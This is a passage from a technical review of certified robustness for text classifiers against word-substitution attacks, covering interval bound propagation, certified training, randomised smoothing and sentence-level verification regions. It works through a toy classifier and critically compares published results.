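IBP can certify almost nothing on a network with ordinary training, so the bound has to become part of the training objective. Let L be the ordinary loss on a text and U an upper bound on the loss over the whole region. To compute U, the program gives the true label its lowest possible score and every other label its highest. Jia and colleagues then minimise

(1 − κ)·L + κ·U,

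where κ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of the worst case. They used 0.8 for film reviews and 0.5 for SNLI, the sentence-pair task. Huang and colleagues attach κ to the ordinary loss instead and lower it from 1 to 0.25 during training, so their worst-case loss ends with a weight of 0.75.

For the toy classifier, take the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a score s and a positive label. "Good" scores 0.1, so L is 0.644. The lowest score in the box is −0.5, so U is 0.974, and with κ = 0.8 the combined loss is 0.908. Every step of the bound is an ordinary formula, so backpropagation can find weight changes that reduce U. These changes can correct real errors or make the intervals narrower.

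Starting with the full box makes training harder, so Jia and colleagues widen it gradually. For the original word's vector φ, they replace each limit with

ℓ′ = φ − ε·(φ − ℓ) and u′ = φ + ε·(u − φ),

and raise ε from 0 to 1. This ε is a fraction of the box, not the radius of a ball. At ε = 0.5, the toy box shrinks to [0, 0.4] × [−0.4, 0.3] and the lowest score rises to −0.2. That smaller box contains no word except "good", so a certificate over it would not cover any substitution. The intermediate boxes are useful only for training.

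Jia and colleagues also raised κ gradually and tested each choice on 1,000 development reviews. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. The bag-of-words model averages the word vectors, so their order has no effect.

| Model | Both gradual | Full κ from the start | Full box from the start | Both full from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 68.8 | 69.8 | 46.6 | 66.3 |
| CNN | 72.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 | 65.3 |
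| LSTM | 62.5 | 63.0 | 43.7 | 62.0 |

A gradually widening box with a constant κ was best for all three models. With κ constant, widening added 9.2 points for the CNN but only 1.0 for the LSTM.

### What certified training achieved

Jia and colleagues compared certified training with ordinary training and with data augmentation on IMDB film reviews. Data augmentation adds four copies of each review with randomly substituted words. The percentages are based on 1,000 test reviews. The attack is Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm, restricted to the fixed lists.

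| Model | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | ordinary | 9.6 | 0.8 |
| Bag of words | augmented | 34.6 | 3.5 |
| Bag of words | certified | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| CNN | ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| CNN | augmented | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| CNN | certified | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| LSTM | ordinary | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| LSTM | augmented | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| LSTM | certified | 64.7 | 63.0 |

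The two columns are less than two points apart after certified training, so the bounds are tight for these networks. The bounds are loose for the other networks, but those networks fail on most reviews under the attack.

Certified training lowered the CNN's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. The certified CNN reached only 86% on its training reviews, so it was underfitting, and making the network deeper or wider did not help. Each training epoch also took two to four times as long. But Jia and colleagues needed only 5 seconds to compute certificates for 1,000 reviews, while the attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

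In 92% of the successful attacks on the ordinary CNN, the network had been more than 70% confident in the correct label of the original review. For the certified CNN, the share was 14%. Attacks on the certified CNN either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed.

On SNLI, where the attacker can change only one short sentence, data augmentation came much closer to certified training. The bag-of-words model scored 68.5% under attack with augmentation and 75.0% with certified training. Randomly altered copies cover a larger share of the possible changes to a short sentence than to a long review.

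Huang and colleagues also worked with short texts, using sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). They allowed up to three substitutions, few enough to compute the exact robust accuracy by exhaustive search. They compared certified training with adversarial training, which adds the worst text that a fast attack finds at each step.

| Training | Unaltered text | Under attack | Exhaustive search |
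|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| Augmented | 85.4 | 72.7 | 71.6 |
| Adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| Certified | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |

Certified training gave the highest robust accuracy, but only 1.9 points more than adversarial training, and it lost 3.3 points on unaltered text. The gap was much larger for typing errors. Under exhaustive search, the network with certified training scored 73.1% and the adversarially trained network 25.8%, although the latter had scored 74.9% under attack. A sentence has many more possible typos than synonym substitutions. In both papers, certified training helped most when the perturbation set was large.

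Counter-fitted vectors helped most when the network had ordinary rather than certified training. The gain of up to 33.2% in verified sentences came under this condition, with at most one substitution allowed.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth

IBP stores a separate interval for each number and does not track how the numbers depend on one another. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes (h₁ + h₂)/2 and (h₁ − h₂)/2, which restores x₁ and x₂. IBP gives h₁ and h₂ the interval [−2, 2], and then gives both restored numbers the same interval. Each pair of layers doubles the width, so after ten pairs the interval is 1,024 times too wide.

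Huang and colleagues expect their bounds to loosen in this way, and they tested only networks with few layers. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time, so on a long review it acts like a deep network. This may explain why Jia and colleagues' LSTM had the lowest certified accuracy of their three models.

Training can counteract the effect. Jia and colleagues built an artificial task in which an LSTM had to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. After certified training, IBP proved the LSTM's answers correct for all 1,000 test sequences. The sequences had at most about ten words, so the result does not show that the method works on long reviews.

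### Attention and linear bounds

Attention layers in transformers are particularly difficult for IBP because they multiply uncertain numbers and then apply softmax. Suppose attention is split between two words, each with a score between 0 and 1. IBP allows each attention weight to lie between 0.27 and 0.73. The next layer's bounds then allow both weights to be 0.73 at once, although real attention weights always sum to 1. *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives loose attention bounds as the reason its IBP training does not extend to BERT.

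Verifiers for transformers reduce this problem with linear bounds, as in the method of Xu and colleagues. They bound each quantity from below and above with linear functions of the input instead of two fixed numbers. In the example with doubling intervals, the verifier keeps h₁ as x₁ + x₂ and h₂ as x₁ − x₂, so half their sum simplifies to x₁ and the interval stays the same.

A product is not linear, so it needs an approximation. If z₁ ≥ ℓ₁ and z₂ ≥ ℓ₂, then (z₁ − ℓ₁)(z₂ − ℓ₂) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives the linear lower bound

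z₁z₂ ≥ ℓ₂·z₁ + ℓ₁·z₂ − ℓ₁ℓ₂.

The verifier ends with a linear function b + Σ aᵢ·xᵢ that never exceeds the true label's lead over another label, where xᵢ is the vector at position i. Its minimum is easy to find over either kind of perturbation set. For l2 balls of radius ε around each word, it is

b + Σ (aᵢ·E(wᵢ) − ε·‖aᵢ‖₂).

For lists of substitutes, the verifier computes aᵢ·E(w) for every listed word w and keeps the smallest value at each position. These minimums are exact because the toy classifier is linear. The verifier certifies the list for "good", but it certifies a ball only below the safe radius of 0.08.

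Verifying a real transformer still requires a region, even with the list. The approximation of a product depends on the limits ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, which must hold for every allowed input. A verifier usually derives these limits from a continuous region around the word vectors, so widely spaced synonyms still make the proof looser.

### Subword tokens

BERT and similar models add a difficulty before attention, because they split many words into pieces, called subword tokens, and give each piece its own vector. A word-for-word region works only if a substitute takes up the same positions as the original. If a model keeps "costly" whole but splits "pricey" into "price" and "y", the substitution moves every later token along by one position, and a box at each position no longer describes the change. The simplex has the same limitation, because all its vertices must have the same length.

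One remedy is to keep only substitutes with the same number of pieces, but this shortens the lists for reasons unrelated to meaning. It also still allows pieces from different substitutes to be combined. Suppose a word's list contains "tasteless" and "dreadful", split into "taste" and "less", and "dread" and "ful". Separate boxes for the two positions allow any combination of pieces, including "tasteful", which is praise. Separate convex hulls allow it too, so the verifier would have to treat each word's pieces as one longer vector. A model with a whole-word vocabulary avoids both problems but gives up the pretrained model's tokeniser.

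### Training word vectors for small boxes

The learned layer of Jia and colleagues shrinks the boxes as a side effect of certified training. Wang and colleagues train the vectors for this purpose directly, with a loss that they call the Embedding Interval Bound Constraint (EIBC). For a word w with substitutes S(w), they measure

d_bound(w) = ‖max |φ(w) − φ(w′)|‖ₚ,

where the maximum runs over all w′ in S(w), separately for each coordinate. For "good" in the toy vocabulary, the largest differences are 0.8 in both coordinates. With p = 1, the norm is the sum of the entries, so d_bound is 1.6.

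Wang and colleagues justify the measure by tracking interval widths through the network. An affine layer multiplies the widths by |W|, the absolute values of its weights, and common activations stretch them by at most a constant factor. For fixed weights, narrower input boxes therefore give a tighter bound on the output widths. In the toy example, the output width is 0.75·0.8 + 1·1.4 = 2, and halving both sides of the box halves it. The guarantee does not hold if later training enlarges the weights. When they continued with ordinary training, certified accuracy did fall, so they stopped after one epoch.

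Reducing d_bound for every word could pull the whole vocabulary together, because chains of neighbours connect even "good" and "terrible". The loss therefore also pushes each word away from M randomly chosen non-synonyms:

L(w) = d_bound(w) − (1/M)·Σ min(d(w, v), α) + α,

where v runs over the non-synonyms and d is the distance in the same norm. Beyond the distance α, pushing a word further away brings no reward. With "bad" and "long" as non-synonyms of "good" and α = 1, the distances are 0.7 and 1.5, and the second counts as 1. The loss is 1.6 − 0.85 + 1 = 1.75. A small α leaves all words close together, which lowers accuracy on unaltered text, while a large one widens the boxes. Wang and colleagues used α = 10 in all their main experiments.

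They tested TextCNN, a small CNN, on IMDB, Yelp reviews and SST-2, a two-label version of SST. Each list contains up to eight neighbours, found using counter-fitted word vectors, and stays fixed during training. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Model | IMDB | Yelp | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, as in Jia and colleagues | CNN | 67.83 | 85.94 | 66.17 |
| IBP, by Wang and colleagues | TextCNN | 76.73 | 88.72 | 69.15 |
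| EIBC, ordinary training | TextCNN | 72.37 | 89.51 | 66.86 |
| EIBC and IBP | TextCNN | 84.78 | 93.66 | 76.95 |

The second and fourth rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same type of network. EIBC added about 8 points on IMDB and SST-2 and 5 on Yelp. The vectors alone, followed by one epoch of ordinary training, came close to full IBP training and slightly beat it on Yelp.

Results are difficult to compare between papers. The first row gives 67.83% for Jia and colleagues' CNN on IMDB, but they reported 74.2%. Their figure is for 1,000 reviews, and they used a language model to remove some substitutes from the lists at test time. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. They do not mention such a filter, and longer lists would lower certified accuracy.

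The choice of norm had a large effect on certified accuracy, which on IMDB was 84.78% with p = 1, 81.47% with p = 2 and 60.60% with p = ∞. The l∞ norm penalises only the widest side of the box, so shrinking the others does not reduce the penalty.

Wang and colleagues also hid a share of each word's substitutes during training and then certified over the full lists. With IBP training alone, accuracy fell rapidly as the hidden share grew. EIBC with ordinary training was more stable, which suggests that its vectors also bring hidden synonyms closer. The hidden words came from the same eight-neighbour lists, so the test does not cover synonyms from a different source.

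### Randomised smoothing over synonym lists

Randomised smoothing requires only the classifier's predicted labels, whereas IBP requires access to every layer of the network. Smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of the input, classifies each one and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this vote, not to the original classifier's single prediction.

SAFER, which Ye, Gong and Liu introduced in 2020, makes the alterations by drawing a substitute for each word at random from that word's list. The proof depends on how much the lists overlap. Suppose an attacker replaces one word with another, and each word's list has ten substitutes, nine of which are on both lists. The random draws for the original and altered texts can then be paired so that they agree 90% of the time, so changing that word can lower the true label's share of the vote by at most 0.1.

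If the attacker changes R words and the lists overlap by at least a fraction q at each position, the true label's share of the vote falls by at most 1 − q^R. Suppose there are two labels, q = 0.9, and the true label gets 95% of the vote. After five changes, its share is still at least 0.95 − 0.41 = 0.54, so the prediction cannot change. After six, the bound drops to 0.48, which is below half, so the prediction is no longer guaranteed.

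This guarantee covers only real texts, not the points between word vectors. It also works for models with subword tokens, since the substitution happens before the tokeniser splits the text. Its weakness is that a word and its substitute can have very different lists, which makes q small. The exact vote is also unknown, so a program estimates it from a sample of altered copies. The certificate therefore holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and computing it takes many passes through the network.

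For BERT on IMDB, Wang and colleagues list certified accuracies of 69.20% for SAFER and 75.25% for CISS, which smooths in a space of learned text representations. Both figures come from the paper that introduced CISS. Wang and colleagues report 84.78% for their own, much smaller network, though certified accuracy does not measure how useful a model is for other tasks.

RanMASK instead hides random words. Suppose that each copy of a 100-word text leaves ten words visible and an attacker changes three. About 73% of the copies hide all three changes, so the true label's share of the vote can fall by at most 0.27. The proof doesn't use a list of synonyms, so it covers any replacement of those three words, including "good" with "bad". For some texts, the guarantee therefore requires the prediction to stay the same when it should change.

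### Randomised smoothing over vectors

Smoothing can also add random noise to the word vectors. For two labels and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, a standard theorem guarantees the vote within an l2 ball of radius

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the true label's share of the vote and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This radius limits the combined movement of all the vectors in the text.

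With σ = 0.1, the noise gives the score of the toy word "good" a standard deviation of 1.25·0.1 = 0.125 around its mean of 0.1, so the share of positive votes is Φ(0.8), or 79%. The certified radius is 0.1·0.8 = 0.08, the same as the maximal safe radius given earlier. Any other σ gives the same radius because the toy classifier is linear.

A certificate of this kind covers a list only if its radius is large enough to include every listed combination. If ten words can each move by 0.6, the distance from "good" to "nice", the combined distance is 0.6·√10, or about 1.9. The required radius grows with the square root of the number of changed words.

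Text-RS follows this approach and treats a synonym substitution as a small continuous movement of a vector. Text-CRS, from 2024, extends smoothing to several kinds of edit by representing each as a change to the vectors, the word order or both, with noise suited to that change. Its certificates can also cover inserted, deleted and reordered words, which a word-for-word box cannot represent. However, each certificate applies only to the kind and size of edit it was computed for.

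Accuracy under attack is a different measure from certified accuracy. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* lists the accuracy of several BERT defences on IMDB under the TextFooler attack, which takes substitutes from counter-fitted vectors. Text-CRS scored 84.4%, RanMASK 22.0% and SAFER 9.5%, compared with 10.3% for BERT without a defence.

SAFER's 9.5% accuracy under attack seems to contradict its certified accuracy of 69.20%, because an attack cannot succeed on a text with a valid certificate. Both figures can be correct if they refer to different perturbation sets or classifiers. TextFooler may use words outside SAFER's lists, or the attack may have targeted a single prediction instead of the vote.

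### Growth bounds and the results of 2025 and 2026

Two recent methods try to make a classifier less sensitive without carrying intervals through it during training. The earlier one, from *Bridging Robustness and Generalization*, uses a growth bound matrix (GBM). Each entry Mᵢⱼ is an upper limit on how fast output i can change with input coordinate j, anywhere in the input domain. If the coordinates move by δⱼ, output i changes by at most

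Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ·|δⱼ|.

Training adds the sum of all entries to the loss. An epoch took 25 seconds on a bidirectional LSTM, compared with almost five minutes for IBP training.

The bound can be looser than IBP's. For the toy classifier, M is (0.75, 1). Replacing "good" with "great" moves the coordinates by 0.8 and 0.6, so the bound allows the score to fall by 1.2, from 0.1 to −1.1. The true score stays at 0.1 because the effects of the two movements cancel. IBP keeps the signs of the weights and gives a minimum of −0.5 over the entire neighbour box.

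The smooth growth bound tensor (S-GBT), which Bouri and colleagues proposed in June 2026, adds a limit on curvature. Each entry Tᵢⱼₖ bounds a second derivative of the output, and the permitted change becomes

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ·|δⱼ| + ½·Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ·|δⱼ|·|δₖ|.

The first sum is already a valid bound, since M limits the slope everywhere in the domain. The second sum is never negative, so for the same network it can only loosen the bound, although Bouri and colleagues describe the result as tighter certified robustness. A curvature term could tighten the bound if the first sum used the actual slope at the original text instead of M. The penalty may still help by changing what the network learns, but experiments have to test that.

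Both methods also bound only part of a classifier. For the LSTM, Bouri and colleagues compute the tensor for the last cell in each reading direction. A certificate for a whole review would also have to account for the earlier cells and the final classification step.

Both papers use the term "certified accuracy" for accuracy under an attack, and neither reports the share of texts with a proof of robustness. The "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% for GBM on IMDB is its accuracy under PSO, an attack that takes substitute words from HowNet. The 90.7% for S-GBT is the accuracy of a CNN under the same attack on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions on ten topics.

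The S-GBT figure also leaves out texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Its accuracy on all unaltered texts was 63.3%, so the share of all texts that it classified correctly under attack was about 0.633 × 0.907, or 57%. The GBM paper describes its test texts as a random sample and mentions no such exclusion. If its figures do count every text, the comparison under PSO looks like this, in per cent:

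| Model and data | S-GBT, unaltered | S-GBT under PSO, as reported | S-GBT under PSO, all texts (estimate) | GBM under PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDB | 79.4 | 92.3 | 73.3 | 84.3 |
| LSTM, IMDB | 88.4 | 92.4 | 81.7 | 84.3 |
| CNN, Yahoo! Answers | 63.3 | 90.7 | 57.4 | 67.3 |
| LSTM, Yahoo! Answers | 66.4 | 89.8 | 59.6 | 68.6 |

On this reading, S-GBT is less robust than GBM in all four cases, and the reported gain of 23.4 points on Yahoo! Answers comes from the different way of counting. Certificates for the trained networks would allow a direct comparison with the 84.78% that Wang and colleagues proved on IMDB, if all the papers used the same lists of substitutes.

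## Experiments that compare balls with word-based regions

A fair test of two perturbation sets would change only the shape of the regions and keep their size, the classifier, the texts and the verifier the same. Most published experiments change the size along with the shape, and some change the training method too.

### How large a ball a classifier can withstand

La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, studied the ball on its own. The maximal safe radius of a text is the distance from its word vectors to the nearest point where the prediction changes. The user chooses which words' vectors may move, often just one, and the rest stay fixed.

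In the toy example, the exact radius for the word "good" was 0.08. Computing the exact radius for a real network is NP-hard, so La Malfa and colleagues look for lower and upper bounds on it.

The lower bound on the safe radius is the largest ε for which a proof of safety succeeds. The proof uses two existing tools, CNN-Cert for convolutional networks and POPQORN for recurrent ones, which enclose the ball in a box and bound each layer with linear functions.

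If an altered text gets a different label, its distance from the original is an upper bound on the safe radius. To find such a text, the program builds a tree in which each level changes one more word. At each branch it tries 1,000 random replacements from the word's nearest neighbours and records the largest drop in the network's confidence. It then concentrates on the branches with the largest drops. A part-of-speech filter removes replacements that would break the grammar.

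The two bounds can stay far apart even if both methods work perfectly. In the toy vocabulary, the true radius is 0.08, but the nearest word with a different label is "bad", at a distance of 0.5. A search over words therefore gives an upper bound about six times the true radius, because the closer points that change the prediction don't correspond to any word.

Real classifiers show a similar gap. On SST, with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, the average lower bound was 0.053. The nearest replacement that changed the label was 0.385 away on average, about seven times as far. The second average covers only words for which the search found such a replacement, so the ratio is a rough guide.

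### What a radius says about real substitutions

To compare vector spaces, La Malfa and colleagues rescale every coordinate to run from 0 to 1 and divide the radius by the diameter of the space, which is √d for vectors of d numbers. If this ratio is above 1 for a single position, no word placed there can change the prediction. They proved this for some words in IMDB reviews, using vectors of ten numbers. The guarantee covers antonyms as well as synonyms, so it is desirable for "the" but undesirable for "terrible".

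Most radii were much smaller. The table compares vectors trained on the classification task with GloVe vectors, all with 50 numbers per word, on 100 texts per dataset. The last two columns give the percentages of texts and of word positions where the search found a single replacement that changed the label.

| Dataset | Vectors | Certified radius ÷ diameter | Texts | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
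| IMDB | task-trained | 0.055 | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| IMDB | GloVe | 0.018 | 39.7 | 5.1 |
| AG News | task-trained | 0.002 | 50.0 | 15.6 |
| AG News | GloVe | 0.005 | 22.4 | 10.8 |
| SST | task-trained | 0.004 | 52.2 | 19.9 |
| SST | GloVe | 0.007 | 81.1 | 37.4 |

The classifier with the larger radius was also harder to fool with word replacements on IMDB and AG News, but easier to fool on SST. Words are spaced differently in the two classifiers' embedding spaces, so a larger ball may contain fewer of the relevant words. The search also took candidate replacements from each classifier's own space, so the two classifiers were tested on different replacements.

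A change of label in this search can be correct. In "it's not horrible just horribly mediocre", the program replaced "horrible" with "gratifying" and "horribly" with "decently", and the prediction changed from negative to positive, as a good classifier's should. The filter checks grammar but not meaning, which La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They consider the radius most informative for task-trained vectors, where distance reflects a word's effect on the label, and less informative for GloVe vectors, where antonyms can lie close together.

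### The effect of longer vectors

The certified radius also depends heavily on how many numbers represent each word. These are the results for task-trained vectors on SST:

| Numbers per word | Accuracy (%) | Certified radius ÷ diameter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.0 | 0.278 |
| 10 | 75.6 | 0.141 |
| 25 | 75.7 | 0.023 |
| 50 | 81.1 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 81.8 | 0.002 |

The radius falls more than a hundredfold while accuracy rises, and geometry explains part of the fall. If a linear classifier gives every coordinate a weight of the same size, and its score for a text stays the same as the vector dimension d increases, then the length of its gradient grows with √d and the safe radius shrinks by the same factor. The diameter also grows with √d, so the ratio of radius to diameter is proportional to 1/d. Going from 5 to 100 dimensions would therefore reduce the ratio by a factor of 20. The rest of the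 fall could come from greater sensitivity or from looser bounds, and lower bounds alone cannot separate the two.

La Malfa and colleagues write that their search over words confirms the trend, but their tables barely support this. NEWS, a set of short news texts, is the only dataset for which they report the search at two vector lengths. When the GloVe vectors went from 50 to 100 numbers, the share of positions with a label-changing replacement fell from 34.0% to 29.1%, so the classifier with longer vectors was slightly harder to fool.

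Counter-fitting had mixed effects. On AG News, it doubled the l∞ lower bound for five-dimensional task-trained vectors, from 0.072 to 0.145. But this classifier's accuracy across the four topics was only 41% before counter-fitting and 46% after. For 50-dimensional vectors trained on Twitter posts, the bound fell from 0.050 to 0.033.

### Finding the words that fix a prediction

La Malfa and colleagues (2021) set the size of the region in advance and looked for the words that must stay fixed. They gave each word a weight, and an optimal robust explanation is the set of fixed words with the lowest total weight that guarantees the prediction while every other word varies within its ball or box. If all weights are equal, this is the smallest such set. A solution always exists, because fixing every word leaves the input unchanged. If no words need to be fixed, the classifier is robust over the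 whole region.

The toy vocabulary shows how the region affects the answer. In this example, the text is "fine nice", and the classifier's score starts at 0.1 and adds 0.75·x₁ − x₂ for each word. "Fine" contributes 0.8 and "nice" 0.45, so the score is 1.35. Any of the four words of praise may replace any other. The lowest contribution among them is 0, so no combination of replacements can bring the score below 0.1, and the smallest explanation is the empty set.

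Over the neighbour boxes, each word's contribution can fall to −0.6, at the corner (0, 0.6). One of the algorithms in the 2021 paper would then proceed as follows:

1. It fixes nothing and asks a verifier for a proof. The verifier finds a failure in which both words move to the corner, with a score of −1.1. Every explanation must therefore contain "fine" or "nice".
2. It tries the smallest set that meets this condition, for example "nice" alone. The verifier moves "fine" to the corner and finds a score of −0.05, so every explanation must contain "fine".
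3. It tries "fine" alone. The lowest score is now 0.1 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.3, the proof succeeds, and the search ends.

The result is optimal because each candidate is the smallest set that satisfies conditions every explanation must meet. But the explanation includes "fine" only because of a corner of the bounding box that is not the embedding of any word.

La Malfa and colleagues speed up this search by first looking for attacks that move only a few words, since each one greatly narrows the possible explanations. For one short review and ε = 0.05, the plain version exceeded its two-hour limit, while the faster version took 79 seconds. A second algorithm looks for the largest set of words that can move freely and discards branches that cannot improve on the best set so far. It took less than a second on the same review but was slower on some other texts.

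### Balls and boxes in the same framework

The time needed rises steeply with the radius of the ball. The table gives averages for both algorithms.

| ε | Words in the explanation | Free-words algorithm (seconds) | Fixed-words algorithm (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 8 | 64 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 | 176 | 340 |
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 2,540 | 3,563 |

The standard deviations are almost as large as the average times, so a few hard texts dominate the averages. At ε = 0.1, the explanation for one film review already had to include every word. On a larger network with 50-word inputs, the search timed out for some ranges of ε.

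La Malfa and colleagues used neighbour boxes in most of their experiments because of these difficulties, the convenience of k and the faster verification. They ran the same algorithms and verifiers on both kinds of region, but they did not match a value of k with a ball of similar size, and they gave no table of running times for boxes. The boxes may have been faster to verify only because they were smaller. The experiment supports k as a convenient setting but doesn't show that a box is easier to verify than a ball of equal volume.

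The classifiers were also small, with at most six layers and about 20,000 parameters, and they read no more than 100 words. La Malfa and colleagues gave each word a vector of five numbers, trained on the sentiment task, because they judged this the best compromise between accuracy and what they could prove. The results may not carry over to larger vectors, since certified radii on SST were over a hundred times smaller with 100 numbers per word. The 40 texts from each dataset were a deliberate mixture of strongly worded and difficult examples, so they do not represent the full dataset.

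### Random changes and worst cases

The same framework can test explanations from other methods. Anchors, a popular one, looks for a few words that usually preserve the prediction when the rest of the text changes at random. An explanation's precision is the share of these random variants that keep the same prediction. La Malfa and colleagues checked whether fixing the same words also guarantees the prediction throughout the neighbour boxes.

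| Network | Dataset | k | Average precision | Robust over the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | SST | 15 | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected | Twitter | 15 | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional | SST | 25 | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional | Twitter | 25 | 0.971 | 5.4% |

La Malfa and colleagues had expected better results, because the boxes are small compared with the range of random variants used in Anchors. But a precision of 0.996 allows four changed predictions in every thousand variants, while a robustness guarantee fails if the prediction changes at any point in the box, even one that doesn't correspond to a word. The two types of network also had different values of k, so the table can't be used to tell which type is more robust. La Malfa and colleagues note that Anchors was never meant to provide such guarantees, and they use their algorithm to add the fewest words needed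 to make an explanation robust.

They also use the framework to detect bias. They call a decision biased if moving only protected words, such as people's names, within their regions can change the prediction. In that case, every robust explanation contains at least one of the names. In one example, a review mentions the actor Salma Hayek and the director Julie Taymor. The box around each word enclosed 375 neighbours, many of which may not be names. A change of prediction inside such a large box is weak evidence that swapping one name for another would change the prediction.

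### Training over a hull, a ball or a box

Dong and colleagues report that training over a convex hull gave higher accuracy under substitution attacks than earlier methods based on an l2 ball or an axis-aligned box. This held for sentiment analysis and natural language inference, the task used in SNLI, and for several types of network.

The result fits the toy vocabulary, where "bad" lies inside the neighbour box of "good" and inside any ball large enough to include a synonym, but outside the hull.

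However, the methods differ in training as well as shape. Jia and colleagues' box method minimises an upper bound on the loss, while Dong and colleagues train on points from a gradient search with a penalty that favours real words. The improvement could come from the shape, the search or the penalty. Accuracy under attack is also only an upper limit on robust accuracy, whereas the box method produces certificates. Running the same gradient search in all three regions would better isolate the effect of shape.

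### Cubes and boxes around whole sentences

Casadio and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison. They represent each sentence as one vector of 30 numbers, derived from the sentence encoder Sentence-BERT, so a text needs one region rather than one per word. Adding or deleting words then doesn't change the number of coordinates.

They used two datasets. In the first, the classifier must recognise questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. In the second, it must recognise medical queries. They drew regions around the positive training sentences, 3,400 about robots and 989 about medicine, and compared two constructions:

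- An ε-cube is an l∞ ball around one sentence.
- A semantic box is the smallest box around a sentence and several altered versions of it, after the rotation described earlier. The alterations include typing errors, word edits such as deletions and changes of tense, and new versions written by a language model called Polyjuice.

They report two percentages for each construction. Verifiability is the share of regions in which a verifier proves that the network always gives the right label. Generalisability is the share of a large set V of newly altered sentences whose vectors fall inside at least one region:

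G = |V ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ)| / |V|,

where S₁, …, Sₙ are the regions. The set V had 144,500 sentences about robots and 11,209 about medicine. The table gives results for a network with ordinary training. ERAN is an incomplete verifier, which can fail to prove true statements, and Marabou is a complete one.

| Dataset | Region | Average volume | Verified by ERAN (%) | Verified by Marabou (%) | New sentences inside (%) |
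|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | cubes, ε = 0.005 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 88.67 | not reported | 1.95 |
| Robot | cubes, ε = 0.05 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.00 | 1.79 | 38.47 |
| Robot | word-edit boxes | 1.28 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.80 | 11.69 | 47.67 |
| Medical | cubes, ε = 0.005 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 97.86 | not reported | 0.09 |
| Medical | cubes, ε = 0.05 | 10⁻³⁰ | 5.00 | 37.96 | 28.49 |
| Medical | Polyjuice boxes | 2.01 × 10⁻²⁸ | 50.09 | 61.57 | 28.74 |

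The fairest comparison is between the larger cubes and the word-edit boxes on the robot data, because their average volumes are nearly equal. Marabou verified 11.69% of the boxes and 1.79% of the cubes, and the boxes also contained more of the new sentences. A box is long only in the directions in which the edits move the sentence, while a cube extends equally in all 30 directions, so less of the box's volume consists of points that no such edit reaches.

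The Polyjuice boxes have about 200 times the volume of the corresponding cubes, which in 30 dimensions is equivalent to making every side about 19% longer. The verifiers proved more of the boxes than of the cubes, so the boxes' advantage cannot come from being smaller. The boxes contained hardly any more new sentences than the cubes, so on the medical data the gain is almost entirely in verification.

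### Why a high verification rate can mean little

The smallest cubes have by far the highest verification rates but contain almost no new sentences. On the medical data, ERAN verified 97.86% of them, but the 989 cubes together contained only 10 of the 11,209 altered sentences.

Each cube is centred on a training sentence and contains almost nothing else as ε approaches zero. The share of cubes that a complete verifier can prove therefore approaches the network's accuracy on those sentences. Running the network once on each sentence measures that accuracy directly, so proofs over tiny cubes are valid but add little to an ordinary accuracy test. The certified ball around the toy word "good" had the same weakness.

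Casadio and colleagues also tested a very large region, a single box around all the positive robot sentences, shrunk to exclude the negative ones. It contained 50.91% of the new sentences, but ERAN could not verify it. The word-edit boxes contained nearly as many, although their average volume was more than 10¹⁹ times smaller, so volume is a poor guide to how many new sentences a region contains.

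Generalisability counts new sentences inside any region, including regions that the verifier could not prove. On the robot data, the word-edit boxes contained 47.67% of the new sentences, but Marabou verified only 11.69% of the boxes, and the sentences could be concentrated in the boxes it could not verify. The two percentages therefore do not give the share of new sentences inside at least one verified region, even when multiplied together. That share would measure what the proofs cover.

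The new sentences also resemble those that define the boxes, because Casadio and colleagues generated them with a mixture of edits that included the kinds used to build the boxes. For a short question such as "Are you a robot?", a random deletion can easily reproduce a sentence that was used to build the box and is therefore inside it. Questions that people rephrase in their own words may fall outside the box much more often.

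A region built from examples also gives a weaker guarantee than neighbour boxes, which cover every combination of listed words. A sentence box contains only the altered versions that someone generated and any others whose vectors fall inside it, so a proof over the box does not cover, for example, every possible deletion of one word. To find out whether a certificate applies to a new sentence, a user has to compute the sentence's vector and check whether it lies inside the box. The proof also takes the encoder as fixed and covers only the small network applied to its output.

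A verified region can contain a sentence that should have a different label. Casadio and colleagues asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?". One of its answers was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which drops the question of whether the listener is human. If this sentence's vector lies in a verified box, the proof guarantees that the network will label it wrongly.

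### The effect of training and the verifier

Casadio and colleagues then trained networks on the worst points that a gradient search found in each kind of region. The table shows the percentage of regions that Marabou verified. The cubes have ε = 0.05. Box training and data augmentation use word edits for the robot data and Polyjuice for the medical data.

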